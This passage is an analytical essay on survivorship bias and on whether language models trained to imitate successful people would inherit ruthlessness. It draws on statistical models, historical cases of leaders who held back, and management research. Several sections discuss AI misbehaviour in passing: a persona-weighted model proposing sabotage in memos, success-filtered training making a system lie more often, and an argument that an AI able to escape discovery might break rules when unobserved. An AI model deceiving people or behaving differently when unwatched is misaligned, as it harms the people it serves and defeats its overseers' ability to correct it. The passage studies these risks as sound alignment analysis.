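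Anyone who studies only the companies that survived will conclude that risky practices improve performance. Books and the business press worsen this bias by concentrating on successful companies. Denrell argues that the same bias makes poorly informed practices look better than well-informed ones, and putting all the money into one project look better than spreading it across several.

Suppose 1,000 people keep the rules and 1,000 bend them. On some scale of career success, both groups average 0 and follow a bell curve, but the standard deviation is 1 for the rule-keepers and 1.5 for the rule-benders. The table shows who would appear in a record that included only people above a given cut-off.

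| Cut-off | Rule-keepers above it | Rule-benders above it | Rule-benders' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 841 | 748 | 47% |
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 | 159 | 252 | 61% |
| 2 | 23 | 91 | 80% |
| 3 | 1 | 23 | 94% |

Suppose everyone below −1 goes bankrupt or gets fired. The surviving rule-benders then average 0.64 and the surviving rule-keepers 0.29, so dropping the failures makes rule-bending look beneficial. Yet rule-benders are slightly less than half of the survivors, because more of them failed. They become more common only when the record concentrates on people well above average, and above a cut-off of 3 they outnumber rule-keepers by 23 to 1. The ratio is also about 23 to 1 among the worst failures, those below −3.

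Fiercer competition has a similar effect. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March, in which firms compete to finish first. As the number of competitors grows, a high average matters less, and the winner is likely to be the firm with the most variable results. Firms with poor averages therefore have a reason to gamble, since they are unlikely to win otherwise.

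### What a reader of the record could conclude

Studying only successes does not make every conclusion wrong. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, point out that a valid inference is possible if the successes are a representative sample and the reader knows how common the trait is in the whole population. By Bayes' theorem,

P(success | bends rules) ÷ P(success) = P(bends rules | success) ÷ P(bends rules)

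In the example, where success means a result above 3, the right-hand side is 94% ÷ 50%, or about 1.9. Rule-benders are therefore 1.9 times as likely as the average person to have a great success. This is correct, since 2.3% of them pass the cut-off and only 0.1% of rule-keepers do. But someone who reads only about the winners would not learn that bending the rules raises the chance of disaster by just as much and leaves the average result unchanged.

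Readers can also mistake the share of successful people who bend rules for the share of rule-benders who succeed. In the example, these are 94% and 2.3%. The economist William Easterly found this mistake in arguments that dictators are good for economic growth. According to a forum post about his work, *are benevolent autocrats good for economic development*, 90% of the countries with outstanding growth were autocracies, but only 10% of autocracies had outstanding growth. NYU DRI's *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat* explains that growth varies much more among autocracies than among democracies, so autocracies have both the best and the worst rates.

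Easterly's paper *Benevolent Autocrats* found that economic growth varied far more within leaders' terms than between leaders. If that is right, many of the booms and collapses under dictators had little to do with who was in charge.

The example also assumes that rule-benders have more variable results. This is plausible for fraud, which can lead to a fortune or to prison depending on whether it is discovered. The closest measurements concern narcissism. *It's all about me* (2007), a study of 111 chief executives in the computer industry between 1992 and 2004, found that narcissists made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies had more extreme and fluctuating results but generally did no better or worse than others. *CEO Narcissism and Global Performance Variance in Multinational Enterprises* (2022) also linked narcissism to variable performance, and attributed the link to risky foreign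 investments. Neither study measured rule-bending, and narcissists can take large risks without breaking the law.

If rule-bending raises the variance, rule-benders could dominate the top even if bending rules makes people less successful on average. If the rule-benders' average in the example were −0.5 instead of 0, about 10 of them would still pass the cut-off of 3, compared with one rule-keeper. Their average would have to fall to −1.5 for equal numbers from the two groups to pass.

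### Why the very best performers may not be the most able

In 2012 Denrell and Chengwei Liu published a model in which winners are not likely to be better than everyone else. This challenges one reason a developer might still want to copy winners after accepting that they were lucky, which is that they were probably better too. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains how the model works.

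Each agent in the model has a fixed level of skill, and most are close to average. The agents go through a series of trials, in which skill raises the chance of success. Earlier successes also raise it, and earlier failures lower it, much as a good first job leads to better ones. Without this feedback, the number of successes rises with skill. When the feedback is strong, the agents with the most successes are less skilled, on average, than those with somewhat fewer. Highly skilled agents succeed so often anyway that feedback adds little to their record. Moderately skilled agents are far more numerous, and a few of them end up with the most successes because they were lucky early on.

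*A normative theory of luck* also emphasizes the assumption that agents differ more in how strongly feedback affects them than in skill. In a simplified illustration with invented figures, half of a group work in steady trades and half in trades where one early hit can make a career. Skill follows the same bell curve in both, with a standard deviation of 1. Each person's outcome is skill plus luck, and luck has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the steady trades and 3 in the others.

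| Outcome | Share from steady trades | Average skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.43 |

People with an outcome of 4 are less skilled on average than people with an outcome of 1, because nearly all of those with a 4 come from trades where luck affects outcomes far more than skill does. Above 4, average skill slowly rises again, but it doesn't return to 0.78 until the outcome is close to 8.

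Denrell and Liu got similar results when they replaced the feedback with random noise. They advised that the highest performers "should not be imitated or praised." In *top performance and strategic opportunities*, his summary of this research, Denrell says that firms with moderately high performance have the highest expected skill. He also describes a study in which correctly predicting an extreme event could be a sign of poor judgment, because forecasters who overreact to weak signals make more bold predictions and are therefore more likely to have predicted a crash that nobody else expected.

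Pop music fits the model well. *A normative theory of luck* reports Liu's analysis of 8,297 acts on the US singles chart between 1980 and 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked at about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single.

Studies disagree about whether cognitive ability keeps rising with pay among top earners. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) linked the wages of 59,000 Swedish men to the intelligence tests they took as conscripts. Scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off at one standard deviation above average. The top 1% scored slightly lower than the people just below them. But *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* found that the relationship gets steeper near the top. As Oikofuge notes, the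 Swedish test also left out motivation, social skills and creativity, any of which might distinguish the best-paid.

Copying the second best can also be a mistake. Denrell and Liu, in *The Outcome-Quality Dip*, showed that a product with a higher market share can have lower expected quality when buyers care about popularity as well as quality. *A normative theory of luck* found a similar dip among academic papers with moderately high citation counts, not among the most cited. A developer would have to know what produces success in a field before deciding whom an AI should not imitate.

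Where the 2012 model does apply, though, imitating people between 1 and 2 instead of those above 3 would avoid many of the rule-benders with little loss of skill. In the example with two standard deviations, 94% of the people above 3 bend the rules. Between 1 and 2 there are 136 rule-keepers and 161 rule-benders, so 54% bend the rules.

### When long survival stops being a sign of skill

Whether people who have stayed at the top for decades are safer models than people who have had one spectacular year depends on the kind of luck involved. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) showed this by simulating an industry of 50 firms. Each new firm has an even chance of being skilled, which adds 1 to its performance, and also draws some amount of luck. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%.

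When the firms draw fresh luck every period, skilled firms become steadily more common among the survivors, because each period is a new test and a firm that passes many tests is probably good. The result can change if a firm keeps the luck it started with, as a company might keep the benefit of a lucky early contract. If this luck follows a bell curve, skilled firms still become more common. If its distribution has a long tail, so that enormous luck is rare but not absurdly rare, the share of skilled firms rises at first and then falls back toward 50%. Firms that have lasted 100 periods are then less likely to be skilled than firms that have lasted 20.

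Since luck never changes in this version, surviving a long time only means that a firm's performance was above some high bar c from the start. A skilled firm needs luck of at least c − 1 to clear the bar, and an unskilled one needs c. With equal numbers of each at the start, the share of skilled firms among those above the bar is

P(luck > c − 1) ÷ [P(luck > c − 1) + P(luck > c)]

For a standard bell curve and for the long-tailed distribution that Denrell and colleagues used in their simulation, the formula gives these shares:

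| Bar (c) | Skilled firms, bell-curve luck | Skilled firms, long-tailed luck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 53% |

If luck follows a bell curve, luck of 10 is so much rarer than luck of 9 that practically every firm above the bar of 10 needed skill to get there. If luck has a long tail, luck of 10 is almost as common as luck of 9, so the extra point from skill hardly matters. Denrell and colleagues conclude that someone looking for good practices should not imitate the firms that remain after many rounds of this kind of selection. The survivors' average performance keeps rising throughout, so an imitator could not tell from their results that their skill had declined.

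Similarly, if ruthlessness gives people a fixed advantage, as skill does in the model, and careers depend on long-tailed luck, ruthless people will be hardly more common at the extreme top than in the whole population. In the rule-bender example, if both groups have long-tailed luck and the rule-benders' luck is 1.5 times as widely spread, rule-benders make up 59% of the people above 3, compared with 94% under the bell curve. Their share never passes 60%, however high the cut-off. Wealth has a long tail, so the bell curve probably exaggerates how far rule-benders would outnumber rule-keepers among billionaires.

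### What reaches the page

An AI trained on text learns about most successful people from their own writing or from what others wrote about them. Authors and editors choose what to include, and their choices can make powerful people look better or worse than they were.

Lifchits and colleagues list several well-known books and articles that draw only on successes, including *In Search of Excellence*, Jim Collins's *Good to Great* (a study of 11 companies), and an article about 39 start-ups worth over a billion dollars. They say it is hard to measure how common such stories are without a systematic survey. Because failures get much less space, these stories make success look more common than it is. Whether they make ruthlessness look more or less common among successful people is less clear, because authors also choose which successes to describe. Lifchits and colleagues illustrate this with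 an imaginary set of 17 successes, 6 of which have some feature. An author who picks five examples from the set can choose four that have it. An author could use this freedom to portray winners as either brutal or modest.

Such stories are persuasive. Lifchits and colleagues asked people to bet on whether a college graduate or a college dropout was more likely to found a billion-dollar company, with a bonus if their founder succeeded. Some people first saw five successful graduate founders, some saw five successful dropout founders from the same five companies, and others saw no examples. The 1,317 people in the main analysis had confirmed that they understood how one-sided the examples were. Even so, 87% of those who saw graduates bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who saw dropouts and 47% of those who saw no examples.

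Many of them also made up reasons for their choice, though the experimenters had offered none. Of the people who saw graduates, 49% wrote an explanation of why their choice would do better, for example that finishing a degree takes persistence. Of those who saw dropouts, 32% wrote one. People who read about ruthless billionaires presumably also make up explanations, and post them online. A language model would then learn both the ruthless conduct and the claim that it made the fortune.

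News coverage probably makes powerful people look worse than they are, because it rarely reports ordinary good conduct, such as a chief executive keeping a promise to a supplier. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analyzed experiments with about 105,000 versions of headlines on the website Upworthy. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the share of readers who clicked by 2.3%. The study didn't measure what editors publish, but editors who can see the clicks have an incentive to run more negative headlines.

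Official histories and authorized biographies tend to play down the winner's wrongdoing and play up the loser's, because their writers depend on the winner. Much of Richard III's reputation as a murderous schemer comes from authors writing under the Tudors, who had overthrown him. For modern governments, this flattery is partly measurable. Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with how bright countries looked from space at night, and estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%. A real growth rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

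Independent writers can also be kinder to winners without meaning to. Denrell told Krakovsky that people call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly, even when the behavior was much the same. Writers may therefore describe a founder who ignored a regulator and got rich as bold, and one who did the same and went bankrupt as a crook.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that about two-thirds of frauds at large companies go undetected. If they are right, the record makes executives look more honest than they are, and it contains undetected false statements among the true ones.

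Nobody has measured the combined effect of all this, so we can't say whether the written record makes successful people look more ruthless than they are or less.

### Learning from winners and copying them

Someone who studies winners to find out what works can correct for survivorship bias. For example, a manager who believes that lying leads to promotion has one less reason to lie after learning how many liars got fired. A system trained by behavior cloning will lie often if its demonstrators did, whether or not the lies helped them, because it is imitating them rather than acting on a belief that lying works.

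Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed how survivorship bias arises in a simple gambling game. They studied systems that learn to predict which action a player took, given the situation and the final score. When a user asks such a system for a high score, it does what high scorers did, so it copies only the successes. The game has three actions, which appear equally often in the training data. One is safe and always pays 1. The other two are gambles, one of which also pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. This gamble produced a third of the runs that ended with a score of 1, so a system asked for a score of 1 will gamble a third of the time. Its average score is then −0.17, although the safe action would have scored 1 every time. More data of the same kind would not help, because the successes would still include the lucky gambles.

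Their remedy is to group runs by behavior and label each run with its group's average score. The lucky gamble is then labeled −2.5, so a system asked for a high score avoids it. In their tests, this system scored a perfect 1.0 on the gambling game, while the ordinary one averaged −0.02. But the method needs the losing gambles to calculate the averages, and many of those are missing from the record of human careers.

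Even with complete data, the remedy corrects for luck but not for character. The rule-benders and rule-keepers in the earlier example have the same average outcome, so they would get the same label. A system trained this way on all 2,000 would bend the rules about half the time. That is better than 94%, but to get much lower, a developer would have to select demonstrators for their behavior as well as their results.

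Survivorship bias therefore weakens the strong version of the reply, that success requires ruthlessness, because much of the apparent evidence for it could come from ruthless people who got lucky. It offers little reassurance about the weak version, because a developer who trains a system on the two dozen people above 3 is training it on 23 rule-benders and one rule-keeper, even though bending the rules does not improve the average result.

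## Successful people who held back

A developer who selects demonstrators for their behavior as well as their results needs successful people who restrained themselves. Showing that such people exist takes cases in which someone could have taken more and declined for reasons other than fear of failing. Some famous examples don't qualify, including Jonas Salk and his polio vaccine. Salk may well have been generous, but he had no patent to give up. When the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow asked him in 1955 who owned the patent, Salk replied that there was none and asked, "Could you patent the sun?" But lawyers for the charity that paid for his research had already looked into a patent and concluded that the vaccine didn't qualify for one.

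### George Washington

Washington's best chance to take power came several months before he resigned as commander of the American army. In March 1783, Congress owed army officers a lot of back pay, and an anonymous letter urged those camped at Newburgh, New York, to defy Congress. Washington called a meeting and talked them out of it. A year earlier, he had rebuked a colonel who suggested making him king. By the time he resigned in December 1783, most of the soldiers had gone home, so to seize power he would have had to raise a new army and probably fight states that had their own militias.

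On 23 December, Washington went before Congress in Annapolis. In his *Resignation Address*, he surrendered "the trust committed to me" and took leave of "all the employments of public life." In its reply, Congress praised him for respecting "the rights of the civil power through all disasters and changes." McDonald's *Cincinnatus Reborn* quotes a congressman who recalled that the spectators all wept. The painter Benjamin West later reported that even George III called Washington "the greatest character of the age."

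Washington's retirement from public life lasted less than four years. According to Hillman's *Resignation of Military Commission*, resigning won him such respect that the Constitutional Convention of 1787 unanimously made him its president, and he was then unanimously elected the first president of the United States. He left that office in 1797 after two terms, though he could probably have won a third. By then he was 65, tired, and under attack from opposition newspapers, so leaving was partly a relief.

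Washington had also wanted power in the first place. He attended the Continental Congress in 1775 in military uniform, which reminded the delegates that he was available to command. He broke British law on principle by leading a rebellion, but he also bent the law for his own benefit. He enslaved more than a hundred people, and as president he brought some of them to Philadelphia. Under Pennsylvania law, enslaved people brought by an owner from another state became free after six months there. Washington had them sent out of the state before the six months were up, and he told his secretary to find a pretext that would deceive both them and the public.

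### Nelson Mandela

Nelson Mandela served one term as president of South Africa, from 1994 to 1999, although the country's 1996 constitution allows two five-year terms. Parliament elects the president, and Mandela's party, the African National Congress, won just under two-thirds of the seats in 1999, so he could have had a second term without breaking a rule or threatening anyone. He had announced years earlier that he would step down, saying that the country should not have a leader in his eighties. In notes for a memoir, he wrote that his colleagues had made him president in 1994 against his advice.

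Mandela was 80 when he left office and would have been 85 at the end of a second term. His deputy, Thabo Mbeki, was already doing much of the daily work of government. Giving up five more years in office was probably a smaller sacrifice for Mandela than it would have been for a man of 50.

Mandela had given up more in 1985, when he turned down President P. W. Botha's offer of release after more than 22 years in prison. The offer required him to reject violence as a political weapon while the government continued to ban the ANC. Accepting would also have damaged his standing in the movement, so self-interest may have played some part, but few people would stay in prison only to protect their reputation.

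Mandela helped found the ANC's armed wing in 1961, left the country illegally to find support for it, and was sentenced to life in prison for sabotage in 1964. He argued that peaceful protest had failed and that sabotage was the form of violence least likely to kill people. An AI that imitated him closely would learn to break laws it considered unjust, which most developers don't want, even if they admire him.

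### Frederick Banting

Banting, a Canadian surgeon, led the work that produced insulin in Toronto in 1921 and 1922. Diabetes had been fatal for children, and patients would need the drug for the rest of their lives, so the owner of the patent could expect a fortune. Banting at first kept his name off the application because he thought a doctor shouldn't profit from such a discovery. In 1923 he and his co-inventors, Charles Best and James Collip, sold the patent to the University of Toronto for a dollar each. The university wanted it mainly to keep anyone else from getting a monopoly.

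Keeping the patent would have hurt Banting's professional reputation, because the medical profession disapproved of doctors who patented medicines. He also did well without it. He won a Nobel Prize that year, and the Canadian parliament voted him an income for life.

Banting cared a great deal about credit. When Collip refused to reveal how he had purified the extract, Banting grabbed him, and Best had to hold Banting back. Banting was furious at having to share the Nobel Prize with J. J. R. Macleod, the head of the laboratory, who he thought had done little. He gave half of his prize money to Best.

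### What the cases prove

One great achiever who wasn't ruthless is enough to show that great achievement doesn't require ruthlessness. Banting is a good example. He had a bad temper, but he didn't need to deceive or exploit people to develop insulin, and he gave up the chance to charge patients whatever they could pay. Mandela is another, unless one thinks his part in sabotage disqualifies him.

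Washington is a weaker exception than his reputation suggests. He showed real restraint with military power, but he was willing to deceive people to keep them enslaved. Giving up an office does not prove that someone is otherwise decent. The Roman general Sulla ordered the killing of thousands of opponents and ruled as dictator, then resigned and retired to the country.

These cases don't refute the strong version of the reply, that *nearly* everyone at the top is ruthless. Suppose history has produced 1,000 people of this rank and just ten had scruples. A writer looking for three examples would still find them. Three hand-picked cases out of 1,000 show only that at least 0.3% had scruples.

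A random sample would be better evidence, but it would have to be large. If 3 of 20 randomly chosen leaders were restrained, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 3% to 38%. The count of presidents who reached their term limits covers many more leaders, and about two-thirds of them left without trying to stay, but many may have left because they had no chance of staying.

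Survivorship bias affects stories about restraint too. Washington and Mandela left behind governments that lasted, which made their decisions to step down look wise. The Roman emperor Diocletian also gave up power voluntarily, in 305, but his successors were soon at war with one another, and few people hold him up as a model.

### Managers who want power and control themselves

Research on managers gives a better idea of whether restraint usually helps or harms a career. McClelland and Burnham (1976) argue in *Power Is the Great Motivator* that the best managers want power but control that desire. They asked managers to write imaginative stories and scored the stories for the need for power, the need to achieve and the need to be liked. By a need for power they meant a desire to be strong and influential, which is milder than wanting more control than the job requires. They also scored the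 stories for self-control, which McClelland usually measured by counting how often the writer used the word "not."

They surveyed more than 50 managers at one large company and judged them by the morale of the people who worked for them. More than 70% of the managers had a stronger power motive than the average person. The better and poorer managers differed most in whether they wanted power more than they wanted to be liked:

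| | Better managers | Poorer managers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanted power more than to be liked (sales) | 80% | 10% |
| Wanted power more than to be liked (research, product development and operations) | 73% | 22% |
| Favored a democratic or coaching style | 63% | 22% |

McClelland and Burnham think that managers who need to be liked make too many exceptions for individuals, which seems unfair to everyone else. Among people with a strong power motive, those with self-control wrote stories in which the hero used power on someone else's behalf, and they tended to win election to more offices. Those who lacked self-control were more often rude, drank too much, tried to exploit others sexually and collected status symbols such as fancy cars. They could inspire team spirit, but their departments often became disorganized when they left.

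In a longer test published in 1982, McClelland and Richard Boyatzis used stories that 237 managers had written on joining the telephone company AT&T. Among those in non-technical jobs, managers with at least a moderate power motive, little need to be liked and high self-control had risen further after eight and 16 years. The pattern did not predict success for managers with engineering responsibilities. Together with Anderson and colleagues' finding that disagreeable people gained no advantage over a similar period, this suggests that ambition helps people rise in large organizations but nastiness does not.

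A patient schemer can have plenty of self-control without having scruples, though. McClelland and Burnham describe a sales manager, under the pseudonym George Prentice, who had exactly the motives they recommend. His colleagues thought he would "walk over his grandmother" to get ahead, and the company promoted him to vice president shortly after he attended one of the workshops where the researchers collected their data. He did become less authoritarian after the workshop leaders confronted him. Burnham also ran a consulting firm in this field, so he had a commercial interest in showing that companies could identify and train good managers.

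### Humble and servant leaders

Studies of humble leaders examine conduct closer to restraint. *Leader expressed humility* (Silard, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combined 99 samples in which humility meant seeing oneself accurately, appreciating other people's strengths and being willing to learn. The table gives some of its correlations, corrected for measurement error.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with leader's humility | 95% interval |
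| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followers' trust in the leader | 9 | 0.61 | 0.51 to 0.71 |
| Followers' job performance | 11 | 0.29 | 0.19 to 0.39 |
| Followers' harmful conduct at work | 5 | −0.04 | −0.13 to 0.06 |
| Team performance | 15 | 0.37 | 0.29 to 0.45 |
| Firm performance | 5 | 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.61 |

These correlations are mostly large for this kind of research, but the one for whole firms comes from only five samples, whose results varied widely. Most of the samples on team and firm performance came from collectivist countries. In the three samples from individualist countries, the correlation was 0.20, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.53.

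It is also unclear whether humility improves performance or good performance makes leaders seem humble. *A fatal flaw* (Fischer, Dietz and Antonakis, 2023) reports four experiments on ratings of "authentic," "ethical" and "servant" leadership. People rated a leader higher on these qualities after learning that the leader had succeeded before. The ratings also predicted objective outcomes when the leader's behavior was the same for everyone, so the link must have come from differences between the raters. The experiments did not test humility, but ratings of humility also depend on followers' judgments of the leader, so they probably have the same problem.

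Research on chief executives is scarcer. Servant leaders put the needs of employees and the community first. In *CEO Servant Leadership and Organizational Profitability*, Kim and Liden (2025) found only one earlier study that linked servant leadership by chief executives to a company's financial results. In that 2012 study, less narcissistic chief executives were more likely to be servant leaders, and servant leadership was associated with a higher return on assets.

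Kim and Liden's study covered 102 large firms in Nigeria. Employees rated the chief executive, and the researchers measured profit three months later, allowing for profit in the previous three years. Employees of servant leaders felt more obliged to help the company, but this sense of obligation had no overall link to profit. It was linked to higher profit only in firms where employees believed their effort should depend on how well the company treated them. Even in those firms, the indirect effect of servant leadership on profit was only 0.01 standard deviations. But the study gives no sign that putting employees first reduces profit.

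### Collins's "Level 5" leaders

The best-known argument for humble chief executives comes from Jim Collins's *Good to Great* (2001). Collins and his team searched the Fortune 500 for companies whose shares had done no better than the market for 15 years and had then returned at least three times as much as the market over the next 15. They found 11, and Collins wrote that all of them had "Level 5" leaders at the time of the change, who combined personal humility with a fierce determination to make the company succeed. He reported that more than two-thirds of the less successful companies he compared them with, in the same industries, had leaders with enormous egos.

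The comparison companies help reduce survivorship bias, but Collins's team knew which companies had succeeded when they described the leaders. Fischer and colleagues' experiments show that this knowledge could easily have made the successful leaders seem more admirable.

In 2008, business professors Bruce Niendorf and Kristine Beck called the way Collins picked his companies a classic example of data mining, according to the University of Wisconsin Oshkosh, where they taught. A search through hundreds of companies for an extreme pattern will turn up some that were merely lucky. They also accused Collins of mistaking association for causation, and they found no evidence that his principles would produce better-than-average results in other companies or periods.

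If luck explains much of a company's record, its later results should be closer to average. Wake Forest University's *Babcock professors scrutinize methodology in best-selling business book* reports that Bruce Resnick and Timothy Smunt criticized Collins for not testing whether the companies' success lasted. When they tested it themselves, only one of the 11 companies continued to outperform by Collins's own measure. Circuit City and Fannie Mae were also among the 11. In 2008, Circuit City went bankrupt and the US government took control of Fannie Mae.

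Collins's evidence therefore doesn't show that humility makes companies great. His leaders are also doubtful models of restraint, because a chief executive can be modest about his own achievements while his company does great harm. One of them was Joseph Cullman of Philip Morris, whom Collins praised for crediting luck and his colleagues. In 2006 a US federal court found that Philip Morris and other tobacco companies had conspired since the 1950s to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. Cullman ran the company for about two decades of that period.

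### What might produce restraint

Psychologists call how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image their "moral identity". In 2012 Katherine DeCelles and colleagues published a study of working adults and a laboratory experiment with students, both testing whether moral identity affects how people use power. Power made people with a weak moral identity more selfish, but it made those with a strong one less selfish. This is more encouraging than the result of Bendahan and colleagues' leadership game, where honest people also became more corrupt over time. But the students only had to recall having power and then decide how much to take from a shared pool, so the experiment couldn't show whether their restraint would last.

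Steven Byrnes, who expects advanced AI to be ruthless by default, has tried to explain why most people are not. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he proposes that the human brain has an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. In his account, when two people are paying attention to each other and one seems pleased, the other feels good, so we come to want people to like us and what we do. We then get the same feeling just from imagining how friends or people we admire would react, which is why we take pride in following norms even when nobody is watching. Byrnes traces the drive to a hypothetical circuit in the hypothalamus.

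According to Byrnes, simply rewarding good behavior would not have the same effect. He thinks that if a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed a rule, the robot would learn to want the programmer to see it following rules, but would not mind breaking them when unobserved.

Approval Reward also makes people seek credit and status, which would explain how Banting could give away a fortune and nearly come to blows over who deserved recognition. Byrnes distinguishes seeking prestige, or wanting others to admire you, from seeking dominance, or wanting to get your way because others fear you. A person who wants prestige has a reason to give up power if people admire those who do. Educated Americans of Washington's time admired Cincinnatus, a Roman who was given almost unlimited power to win a war and then went back to his farm. Washington gave up the means of dominance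 when he resigned, and he gained great prestige. But his prestige then made him president, so wanting admiration can also lead people to power.

Whether people hold back also depends a lot on whose approval they want. Byrnes thinks that the desires people endorse in themselves are roughly those that would impress their friends and idols. So an entrepreneur whose idols got rich by crushing their competitors could feel proud of doing the same.

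People may also stop because they have enough, as Vasco Grilo argued. Economists often model satisfaction as the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. On that assumption, someone with $10 million would refuse an even chance of $1 billion if losing would leave them with less than $100,000, because losing would divide their wealth by more than 100, while winning would only multiply it by 100. Diminishing returns can thus explain why rich people avoid dangerous gambles, but not why anyone would turn down a risk-free gain, since more money would still add some satisfaction. Someone who turns one down must want no more money or have some other reason to refuse, such as Banting's belief about what a doctor owes his patients.

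### Whether restraint needs an audience

Washington, Mandela and Banting made their choices in public, and people admired them for it. We can't tell from these cases what they would have done if nobody had found out.

Byrnes discusses this question in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. This works because getting caught is at least possible. An AI powerful enough to make discovery practically impossible might never have that thought. The optimist replies that people also take pride in their virtues for their own sake. Some try to live up to what Jesus would think of them, or even a cartoon character, whom they can't gain anything by deceiving.

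The pessimist then argues that pride needs occasional contact with people who could really catch you, and that people with unchecked power over others tend to behave badly. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, saying he had "plenty of power for 30 years yet stayed pretty sane and humble."

Lee Kuan Yew is a poor example of restraint in using power. As prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, he lived modestly and kept corruption low, but his government held opponents for years without trial, and he sued critics for defamation. He stayed in the cabinet until 2011, by which time his son was prime minister. He also had to face elections, and Singapore depended on foreign investors, so his power always had some limits. At most, his career shows that someone can hold great power for decades without using it to get rich.

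The rich Dutch households that forwarded misdelivered envelopes of cash are better evidence that people can hold back without an audience, since they didn't know anyone was watching. But the sums were small, and the households already had plenty of money. Larger cases are hard to find because a person who secretly passes up a fortune or an office usually leaves no record of it. Even if such people are common, an AI trained on the record would have few examples of them to imitate.

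## How imitation learning could pass on the traits of successful people

A shortage of restrained people in the record would matter less if an AI could learn a tycoon's skills without his ruthlessness. Whether this is possible depends partly on how a language model represents the people whose writing it learned from.

### A model of many kinds of people

A language model can imitate many different people, rather than blending everyone in its training data into one average person. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a model fresh from pretraining to an author who can write many characters. Its three authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one example, a Claude base model completes a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a vice president's job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a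 lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needs some representation of David's ambition, and it could use the same representation to continue an office memo or a politician's speech.

In the simplest version of this account, each text comes from one type of person, and the model weights its predictions by how likely each type is:

P(next words | text) = Σₖ P(type k | text) × P(next words | text, type k)

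Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the people who write memos about a rival company are ruthless. Ruthless writers propose sabotage in 40% of their memos and other writers in 2%. Without any clue about the writer, the model will propose sabotage about 4% of the time. If the memo opens with a boast that ruthless writers make ten times as often as others, the probability that the writer is ruthless rises to 34%, and the probability that the model proposes sabotage rises to 15%, although the training data haven't changed.

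Developers then train the model to play one character, the helpful assistant that users talk to. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three models. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played up to 275 roles, and compared this with its activity when it answered normally. The normal assistant was close to roles such as consultant, analyst and reviewer. In two of the three models, narcissist and zealot were among the roles least like it.

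This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that the default character is closer to a conscientious office worker than a conqueror. But we can't infer from it how that character would behave with more power. Lu and colleagues also found that training ties models only loosely to this character. For example, models drifted away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal patterns for particular traits form early in pretraining, and that researchers can still use them to push the finished model toward those traits. A model can therefore probably still play ruthless characters after post-training, even if it rarely does.

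### What a success filter does

A developer who wants a good negotiator might train a model only on deals that closed. Bayes' rule shows how such a success filter changes the mix of people in the data:

odds of a ruthless demonstrator afterward = odds before × (success rate of ruthless people ÷ success rate of others)

If 10% of the demonstrators are ruthless, and ruthless people succeed 1.5 times as often as others, then about 14% of the successful demonstrators are ruthless, because the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1.5 to 9.

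| Ratio of success rates | Ruthless share after the filter |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 14% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 17 | 65% |

The ratio of 17 comes from the earlier example in which rule-benders had more variable results than rule-keepers, before rounding (2.28% ÷ 0.135%).

The personality research suggests much smaller ratios. If very psychopathic people are 1.4 to 2.4 times as common at the top as elsewhere, they succeed at about 1.4 to 2.5 times the rate of other people. At those ratios, if ruthless people were 10% of the population, they would be between 13% and 22% of successful people. The ratio would have to be above 9 for them to become the majority.

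The same rule applies to single actions. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) studied training only on successful attempts, a common step in training language models. This training multiplies each action's probability by that action's success rate, then divides by the average success rate.

Suppose a salesman lies in 10% of his negotiations. He closes 30% of deals when he lies and 20% when he is honest, so he closes 21% overall. A system that learns only from his closed deals will lie 14% of the time and close 21.4% of its deals. It lies over 40% more often than he did but closes only 2% more deals. Russo proves that, for a single decision like this, the relative gain always equals the variance in success rates across actions, divided by the square of the average success rate. When all actions succeed about equally often, learning only from successes changes almost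 nothing. If one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, a system that used to choose them equally often will choose the better one only 50.5% of the time after this training.

A very strict filter can do more damage. In another of Russo's examples, a system chooses among 100 options. One reliably yields about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but vary widely. A developer who keeps every result that is at least fairly good will favor the reliable option, but one who keeps only the very best will favor the volatile ones, as in the earlier examples of survivorship bias. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that existing methods of learning from past outcomes don't necessarily improve performance.

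Russo shows that exact filtering can't lower the success rate, as long as the filter uses the developer's definition of success. In the sales example it may not, because the filter counts every deal that closed, while the developer presumably wants deals that customers won't regret.

### Text and recorded action

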